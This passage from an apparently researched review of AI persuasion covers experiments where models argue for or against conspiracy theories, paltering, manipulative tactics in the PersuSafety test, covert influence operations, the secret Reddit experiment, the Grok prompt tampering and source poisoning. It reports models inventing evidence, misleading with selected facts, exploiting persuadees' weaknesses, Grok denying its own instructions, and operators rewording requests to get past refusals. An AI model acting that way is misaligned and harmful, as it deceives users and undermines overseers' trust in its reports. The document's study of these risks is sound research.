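These results don't show that lies persuade better than facts. Llama-3.1-405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also added no persuasiveness across all the conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable either. Fine-tuning open-weight models on about 9,000 successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without changing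 their persuasiveness.

The positions in these experiments were political opinions, which a fact-checker can't mark true or false. The study therefore measures the accuracy of the supporting claims, but it can't show whether a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

In four studies with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale took part. The researchers excluded committed believers and committed sceptics because the two groups differ in many other ways, which would have confounded the comparison. They randomly assigned a model to argue for the theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). In every study but the third, the system prompt allowed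 the model to invent evidence.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to almost never refuse. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, but OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of bunking conversations. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied a series of invented facts.

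Large changes were more common after debunking. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking. Costello and colleagues think this may show that truth has an advantage in the changes that matter most. But part of the difference may arise because the average participant started at 55 and so had more room to fall than to rise.

In the first study, participants also preferred the bunking agent, which misled them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking agent's, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after bunking (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). They rated the two agents as about equally unbiased. They probably preferred the bunking agent because they had picked theories they found partly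 credible, which the debunking agent had to contradict. The second study had a similar pattern. However, when the researchers pooled the compliant conversations from all four studies, the debunking agent got the better ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal. At a minimum, operators can't rely on users' ratings to detect an agent that misleads them.

Corrections worked well. After the bunking conversations, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the bunking conversations. The participant worried about chemtrails went from 99% to 10%. But these conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came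 immediately and the corrector could read the first agent's secret instructions, whereas people misled outside an experiment seldom find out.

### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third study, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told the standard GPT-4o to always use "accurate and truthful arguments". Bunking then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by 10.98. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% for bunking and barely changed for debunking (4.5% to 4.0%).

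The constraint worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory instead, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, it did argue for the theory, but with 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two gives roughly the overall result:

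$$0.852 \times 7.6 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.3$$

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. By this arithmetic, however, weaker arguments reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.6, and the changes of side reduced it by about three more, so weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The comparison with the second study is weakened because the researchers recruited participants for the two studies separately, and those in the third study were on average 11 years younger. The difference between bunking and debunking within the third study doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to those conditions.

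### Paltering

Even with the constraint, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. The most accurate quarter of bunking conversations raised belief by 5.1 points under the constraint, compared with 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or using true statements selectively to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial example in which an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

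Bayes' rule, extended from a single remark to several facts, shows how much damage selection can do. Let $C$ mean that the conspiracy theory is true, and let $S$ be the set of facts that the agent mentions. If the facts are independent and the persuadee takes them at face value, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\neg C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \prod_{i \in S} \frac{P(e_i \mid C)}{P(e_i \mid \neg C)}$$

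Suppose there are 20 true facts. Five of them are twice as likely if a theory is true as if it is false, and the other fifteen are half as likely. Someone who starts with even odds on the theory and hears all 20 facts should end up at odds of 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. If they hear only the first five, they end up at 32 to 1, or about 97%.

A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would give both conversations a perfect score, because every fact in $S$ is true. The deception comes from the facts missing from $S$. To detect it, a checker needs to know what else the agent could have mentioned and whether the conclusion still holds once those facts are included. This is feasible for a fund with a prospectus, but much harder for the Kennedy assassination, where the relevant facts fill thousands of pages and people disagree about which are relevant.

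People are not very reliable judges either. Liang and colleagues asked human raters to label several kinds of misleading answers, including paltering, and the raters agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

A model may palter without being told to deceive. Liang and colleagues compared two small older Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful. Outright falsehoods also increased. When Llama-3-8B knew that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. The researchers' estimates of what the model believed did not worsen to the same degree, so the training seems to have made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. A company that trains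 a sales agent on customer ratings or purchases could unintentionally produce the same result.

### Differences between models

The fourth study by Costello and colleagues tested four frontier models from early 2026, which kept their default safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table compares their bunking conversations with those from the first three studies.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims |
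|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | +4.55 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini mostly followed the prompt. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so an operator who tried to use it this way would have spread disbelief in the theory.

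The false-claim rates count every claim that supports the agent's side, including direct statements of the theory itself, so a bunking agent's rate rises just from stating its conclusion. Even so, the rates support the idea that falsehoods are not what makes an agent persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest effect, while Gemini made the largest share and had the smallest effect. Gemini had the largest effect when debunking, with a drop of 25.3 points, compared with 18.5 for Grok and 17.1 for Claude. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to which current model would comply.

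### What people would post

The fourth study also found that the truth had a clear advantage. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion who would publish one against it by 22.2 points. Bunking by Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and bunking by Gemini had no detectable effect. In conversations where the model complied, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking did.

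This happened even though the two kinds of conversation moved private belief by similar amounts. The gap was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved in the agent's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that might be false, because being wrong in public damages their reputation. If so, bunking agents would spread a theory more slowly than their effect on belief implies.

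For ethical reasons, nobody published anything. The researchers argue that participants' wish to please them can't explain the results, because it should have affected belief ratings and sharing equally, yet bunking changed beliefs and had little effect on sharing. But a wish to look sensible could affect a public post more than a private rating, and it would push people only away from conspiracy theories. It could also be stronger in a university survey than on an anonymous account.

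### Which part of a debunking conversation works?

If people respond to evidence, it's odd that bunking works as well as debunking. *Just the Facts* helps explain this. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, the researchers changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time and measured how far belief fell.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
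|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoned counterargument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard debunking | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
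| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Among the debunking agents, only the one without facts did clearly worse. It still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on rapport or on wearing people down. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among those with low trust.

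The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so some of the other features may have smaller effects that it missed. The "no facts" prompt removed several things at once, including sources and precise details, so we can't tell which of them people were responding to.

The debunking results are encouraging because they suggest that conspiracy believers respond to argument. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. But every agent in the study was debunking, so the results don't show whether people were responding to true evidence or to anything that looks like evidence. The bunking results suggest that they respond to anything that looks like evidence. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points even though 88.6% of its supporting claims were false. A persuadee can weigh an argument about the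 melting point of steel but can't check the temperature in the middle of a chat. Both kinds of agent persuade by supplying apparent facts, so a person who is open to evidence can be persuaded by either.

### When few facts exist yet

Classic conspiracy theories are easier for an AI agent to debunk because people have spent decades collecting rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested agents on theories too new to have such material. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiracy belief about it. They ran another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 people who held a conspiracy belief about that event.

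A conversation with Gemini lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. These effects are smaller than those for classic theories, but surprisingly, they are more than half as large.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model used less evidence and reasoning than it does against classic conspiracy theories. It spent more of its replies on how little was known, on open questions and on the need for reliable sources. More information was available about Kirk's killer, and the model argued much as it does against classic theories. Conversations about Kirk raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points, while those about Trump had no clear effect,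 perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation yet.

The researchers also tested whether the conversations affected later beliefs. Two months after the first conversations, a second gunman was found on Trump's property, and people who had talked to the debunking agent had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers ran an equivalent test about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no difference, so it is possible but unproven that the effect carries over to later events.

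### Questions with a known answer

Research on conspiracy theories requires someone to decide which side is true, a problem that quiz questions avoid. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to persuade them to choose the right or the wrong answer. People went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one.

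Much of this large apparent advantage for the truth probably isn't persuasion, because someone who already knows the right answer counts as going along with an agent that recommends it. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5), though there was little room for improvement on the right ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by looking only at cases where the agent disagreed with the person. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On questions the students were unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right. On questions they had felt confident about, the model persuaded them more often in the first conversation when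 it was right (84%) than when it was wrong (57%). This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of their own to recognise a bad argument.

However, confidence gave students only limited protection. In a later experiment, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the model talked 48% out of their answer if it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 38% if it had been right in all four. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that four consecutive errors had reduced students' trust in the model. Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model talked 21% out of their answer if it had always been wrong, and 67% if it had always been right.

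Conspiracy theories and political questions resemble the condition without feedback. For example, someone who discusses the Moon landings with a chatbot is not shown the correct answer afterwards.

### When the model is wrong

This matters more when an agent meant to correct false beliefs has its own facts wrong. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the debunking researchers' own model countered a doubtful theory about Kirk's killing with the false claim that he had not been murdered, presumably because he died after Google had collected its training data. The prompt had asked for an evidence-based dialogue.

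A truth constraint would not have helped. A model told to use only accurate claims can leave out those it believes are false, but it can still mislead people with false claims it believes are true. The constraint worked for GPT-4o because the model could tell well enough which claims about familiar theories were false. GPT-5.2's resistance to bunking presumably has the same limit, because a model that refuses to argue for theories it considers false would also refuse to argue for a real conspiracy it had wrongly dismissed.

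The debunking experiments have a related limitation, because the agent argued against whatever theory the participant had named. In the first three studies by Costello and colleagues, an automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, but the topics included whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still unresolved. A 12-point fall in belief on such a topic is evidence that the agent persuaded people, but not that their beliefs became more accurate.

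*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs, which the researchers had measured before the debates. Such an advantage would help the truth only where the model is right, and a mistaken model might be especially persuasive when defending its mistakes. However, in side-by-side comparisons, arguments against the model's own view tended to get higher ratings for quality, and the study's results are preliminary.

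Corrections are also less reliable in this case. The corrective conversations worked because the second copy of GPT-4o could identify which of the first copy's claims were false. If both copies share the error behind a false claim, the second is unlikely to correct it, and could "correct" a true claim instead. The corrector would need a different source of information, such as a web search or a person who knows the subject.

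The Trump experiment offers a more cautious approach for cases where facts are scarce. "We don't yet know why he did it" was true that week regardless of what investigators found later, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by about 7 points. But the model itself chose to stress uncertainty, and it also offered evidence and reassurance. Nobody has yet randomly assigned agents to either stress uncertainty or argue a firm case, so we don't know whether admitting ignorance caused the drop.

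## How are persuasive systems misused or tampered with?

People misuse or tamper with persuasion agents in four main ways. An operator may have a harmful aim, or may persuade people without their consent for a respectable aim. Someone may also change an agent's instructions without permission, or plant false material in the sources it learns from or searches. All four have happened, but hardly anyone has measured how much the known cases changed people's beliefs. Steadier reasoning would have prevented few of these cases, because an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs can still follow a bad instruction or trust a bad source.

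### Operators with harmful aims

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse to persuade people of things that would harm them. Its test, PersuSafety, contains 472 tasks with unethical goals, which cover relationships, marketing, careers, finance, privacy and health, and 100 tasks with neutral goals. In one task, the agent must sell a questionable retirement plan by overstating its returns. The agent knows the true facts, but the persuadee (GPT-4o playing a person) does not. The conversation can last up to 15 turns.

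Human annotators counted a refusal only if the model named the ethical problem, clearly declined and kept declining. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, and Mistral-7B carried out most of them. The other six were two GPT-4o models, two small Llama models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. Commercial models generally refused more often than open-weight ones, but the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B refused more often than the GPT-4o models.

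Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the conversations that went ahead, scoring each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The comparison between models is rough because each model's scores cover only the tasks it accepted, and Claude's set was smaller and different. But it suggests that a model's refusals are a weak predictor of how it will behave in the tasks it accepts.

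The researchers also gave the simulated persuadees personalities, such as "anxious" or "conflict-averse", and varied whether the agent knew about them. Knowing a persuadee's weaknesses made the tactics worse, even when the goal was neutral:

| Model and tactic (neutral goals) | Weaknesses unknown | Weaknesses known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
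| Llama-3.1-8B, emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

The agents also adapted their tactics to the persuadee. On unethical tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals with emotionally sensitive persuadees and 1.12 with resilient ones.

In the prompt they print, Liu and colleagues tell the agent to choose its strategies according to the persuadee's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". These results therefore show that the models will exploit a weakness on request, not that they do so spontaneously. This is directly relevant to malicious operators, but it is much weaker evidence of how the models would behave for an honest operator whose prompt contains no such instruction. Adding time limits or penalties for failure had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average score on neutral tasks from 0.24 to 0.29.

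All eight models are now old, and newer studies address only some of the same questions. Of the four frontier models that Costello and colleagues told to promote conspiracy theories, only GPT-5.2 mostly declined. In Nogueira and colleagues' essay experiments, five turns of ordinary conversation could overcome a model's refusal. Neither study tested whether current models exploit a persuadee's known weaknesses.

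### Covert influence operations

Most evidence about real operators with harmful aims comes from AI developers, who publish reports after banning the accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic rate many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the operation's own accounts, from Category One to Category Six. OpenAI put a cluster of accounts called "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because it posted on a single platform with no sign of wider spread.

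The operations in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026).

| Operation | Main use of the language model | Category and known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform targeting Malaysian voters | Building voter profiles, running about 1,000 fake X accounts, rewriting news | Two: no sign that it reached real communities |
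| "International Burke Institute", promoted from Russia | Writing posts and replies | Low Three: few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Planning campaigns, inventing personas, writing in six languages | Three: channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards carried the material |
| Fake Bengali news for rural Bangladesh | Inventing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three: videos appeared on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience |
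| Fake journalists run from Iran | Supporting a campaign that placed almost 100 articles | Four |
| Front "think tank" in Latin America, run from Russia | Mostly writing internal reports | Five |

According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the last two are the first operations that OpenAI has reported as high-impact. The Russian one, which aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, got the highest rating but made little use of AI for persuasion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI usually did not see them creating campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how people in Latin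 America did much of the published research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

Persuasive machine-written text therefore can't explain much of that operation's reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly concluded that in earlier cases, engagement depended less on the use of AI-generated content than on how popular the posting accounts already were. This fits the evidence from campaign texting and Kalla's eight-week experiment, where getting people's attention was harder than persuading them.

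Most of these operations used models to produce posts and articles in bulk. Few used a persuasion agent like those in the laboratory studies, where one model holds a long conversation with one person. A 2025 operation came a little closer. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that sold political influence to clients through more than 100 bot accounts. Claude helped decide how the bots engaged with other users, and the operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts.

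The ratings probably miss a lot, because a developer can see only what happens on its own service, and operators can download open-weight models and run them elsewhere. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they aren't a representative sample. Overstatement is also a risk, because operators who report to a superior or sell to clients have an obvious reason to exaggerate. For example, the Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of interactions for one official's account, which Anthropic could not verify.

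### Would a consistent model refuse?

Propagandists can use a persuasion agent even if its reasoning is stable. One operation described in Anthropic's report ran about 70 fake local news sites for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The two versions contradict each other, but a consistent reasoner could write both, because writing an argument doesn't require believing it.

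Inconsistency matters more when it affects whether the model helps. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Claude also refused some requests from the Malaysian platform's operator, and at one point identified a document as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability.

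That resembles the flaw Sundaram and Alwar described, since rewording the request changed the answer but not the purpose. A model that judged requests consistently would be harder to get round this way. But it would still have to recognise the purpose, and many of the tasks in these operations, such as summarising a Telegram channel or drafting an internal report, look harmless when the model sees them one at a time.

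### Persuasion without consent

The University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView had a respectable purpose, to find out whether AI can change people's minds outside a laboratory. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, it ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers reviewed the AI-generated comments before posting them.

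The accounts hid that a machine was writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that they also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice adds that a separate bot scanned users' profiles so the replies could suit each user.

A false identity like this can work as false evidence. Readers have good reason to give extra weight to a survivor's view of sexual assault, but this experience was invented, so the comment is manipulative even if every general claim in it is accurate.

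The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum's 3.8 million members about it in late April 2025, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The moderators called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

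The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it said that the principal investigator had received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The 137 deltas that the accounts earned are therefore most of what is publicly known about the effect.

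People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which is the usual argument for secrecy. But in *Just the Facts*, a warning only slightly reduced the debunking agent's effect. A study with consent might have been somewhat less realistic and still found the effect it was designed to detect.

Unstable reasoning had no obvious part in the harm. A consistent and accurate model could have posed as a trauma counsellor just as easily, and might have been more convincing. Human review did not prevent the deception, because the reviewers were also running it. Sundaram and Alwar listed human review among their guardrails, but it offers little protection unless the reviewer is independent of the operator.

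### A changed system prompt

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. The topic was "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans.

Grok began to bring up claims of a white genocide in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it wrote about attacks on white farmers and called the genocide claim "highly debated", as quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. That wording is misleading because it presents a conspiracy theory as an open question. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

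xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it broke the company's policies and "core values". Its review process for prompt changes already existed, but whoever made the edit had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that the culprit was an insider, though it named nobody. It also began publishing its system prompts. This was the second such incident in three months, since xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers in February too, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

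Nobody seems to have measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind, but there are reasons to doubt that many did. People who ask about baseball and get a paragraph on South Africa are more likely to be confused than persuaded, and the edit was so clumsy that it was quickly exposed. An instruction to argue for the theory only when South Africa came up would have been much harder to notice. But Kalla's hidden chatbot worked similarly and barely moved attitudes, so a subtle edit might go unnoticed for longer without changing attitudes much, at least on subjects that people seldom raise.

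Users could not find out what had happened by asking Grok, because a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of what they are. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when CNBC asked Grok whether it had instructions to promote the "white genocide" theory, it answered no and said its purpose was to give factual answers.

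The incident happened much more because the model followed its instructions than because it reasoned poorly. Models follow their system prompts because operators need them to, and they cannot reliably tell an authorised prompt from an unauthorised one. A model with firm and accurate beliefs about South Africa might have resisted the instruction, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in the bunking experiment. Consistency alone would not have prevented the incident, because a model could have followed the new prompt and repeated the theory without contradicting itself.

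### Planted sources

A model may repeat falsehoods that it learned from web pages during training or found through a search engine during a conversation. "LLM grooming" means publishing falsehoods online in the hope that models will pick them up in one of these ways.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In 2025 it had nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard.

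NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not released all its prompts or its coding scheme, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

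The study's own audit took place on a single day in April 2025. It put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood. The other 30 still give some cause for concern, since about a third of them presented the Pravda page as part of "conflicting reports" and only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

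### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited these sites because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims, such as those about particular biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three questions about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to every kind of question.

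This is decent evidence that the Pravda network has not corrupted chatbots in general. It is weaker evidence against grooming as a tactic, because planted material should work best in data voids, where it competes with the fewest other sources. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the Pravda sites copy whatever pro-Kremlin outlets publish. But a network that publishes millions of articles may fill many voids without aiming at them.

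Inventing an event also creates a data void, because no honest outlet has reported on something that didn't happen. One false story claimed that, according to Human Rights Watch, 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites carried it. In April 2026, NewsGuard asked Claude a question that assumed the story was true, and Claude confirmed the figure and cited one of those sites.

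That audit tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Claude repeated false claims in 3 of 20 answers to questions phrased as an ordinary user might ask them, and in 2 of 10 answers to prompts that imitated a propagandist. NewsGuard calls this a sharp deterioration, since Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers in the seven previous audits. But with only 20 answers to ordinary questions, the true rate of repeating falsehoods for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The claims come from NewsGuard's proprietary database, so outsiders can't easily judge how typical they are.

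The two sets of audits disagree less than their headlines suggest. Each found that chatbots sometimes repeat planted or fringe claims, mostly when the question is specific and there is little reliable coverage. The audits differ mainly in how many such questions they included. Neither measured how often real users ask these questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated usage data, which would help establish this.

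Publicity about the Pravda network may make the problem slightly worse. Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network could raise its sites in search rankings, since search engines tend to treat links as a sign of importance. Filtering training data can help, and the developers of TildeOpen, an open language model, removed the network's sites from theirs. But this filtering doesn't block pages that a chatbot later finds through search.

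Unstable reasoning contributes more here than in the other cases. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated the same question, Gemini's verdict on a false claim differed in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. Gemini also supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Some of its users would therefore have received, by chance, the falsehood and others the correction.

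Language can have a similar effect. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models on ten contested claims about the war in Ukraine, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. Developers had adapted the models from a common base for different linguistic communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. This is better evidence than Sundaram and Alwar's Spanish test that changing the language can alter what a model affirms, though it doesn't show that planted material caused the difference.

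Consistency would not protect a model from a bad source. A consistent model that had accepted the Tisza figure would give it to everyone who asked, in every language. That could mislead more people than an unstable model does, but an auditor could discover the error by asking only one question.

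## Does unstable reasoning by itself justify guardrails?

Unstable reasoning justifies guardrails only if persuasion also spreads an agent's mistakes and the people it persuades often can't spot them. Both seem to be true of current models, so Sundaram and Alwar's conclusion still holds. But their argument supports checks on what an agent claims much better than it supports limits on what an operator may use it for.

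### The argument, step by step

Sundaram and Alwar go straight from the instability of a model's reasoning to the need for guardrails. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. The agent's reasoning is unreliable, so some of what it argues is false.
2. When the agent persuades people, it passes some of these errors on to them.
3. The people it persuades cannot easily detect the errors.
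4. If an activity spreads errors that the people affected cannot easily detect, someone else should limit it.
5. Therefore, the use of language models as persuasion agents needs outside limits.

Contradictions do prove that a model is unreliable. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a model that accepts both, or rejects both, has given one wrong answer. If it does this on a share $c$ of pairs, at least $c/2$ of all its answers are wrong. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, it accepted both statements or rejected both in 57 of 480 pairs, so at least 57 of its 960 answers (6%) leaned the wrong way.

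However, the operator often chooses the position the model argues for, and then what the model would conclude about it may hardly matter. Unreliable reasoning then mainly affects the supporting claims.

The bunking experiments showed that agents can pass on false beliefs, though not equally to everyone. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people who changed their opinions tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also had a higher "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which apparently doesn't protect people from persuasion. The "only" in the title is hard to reconcile with the much larger experiments in which the average participant's opinion shifted.

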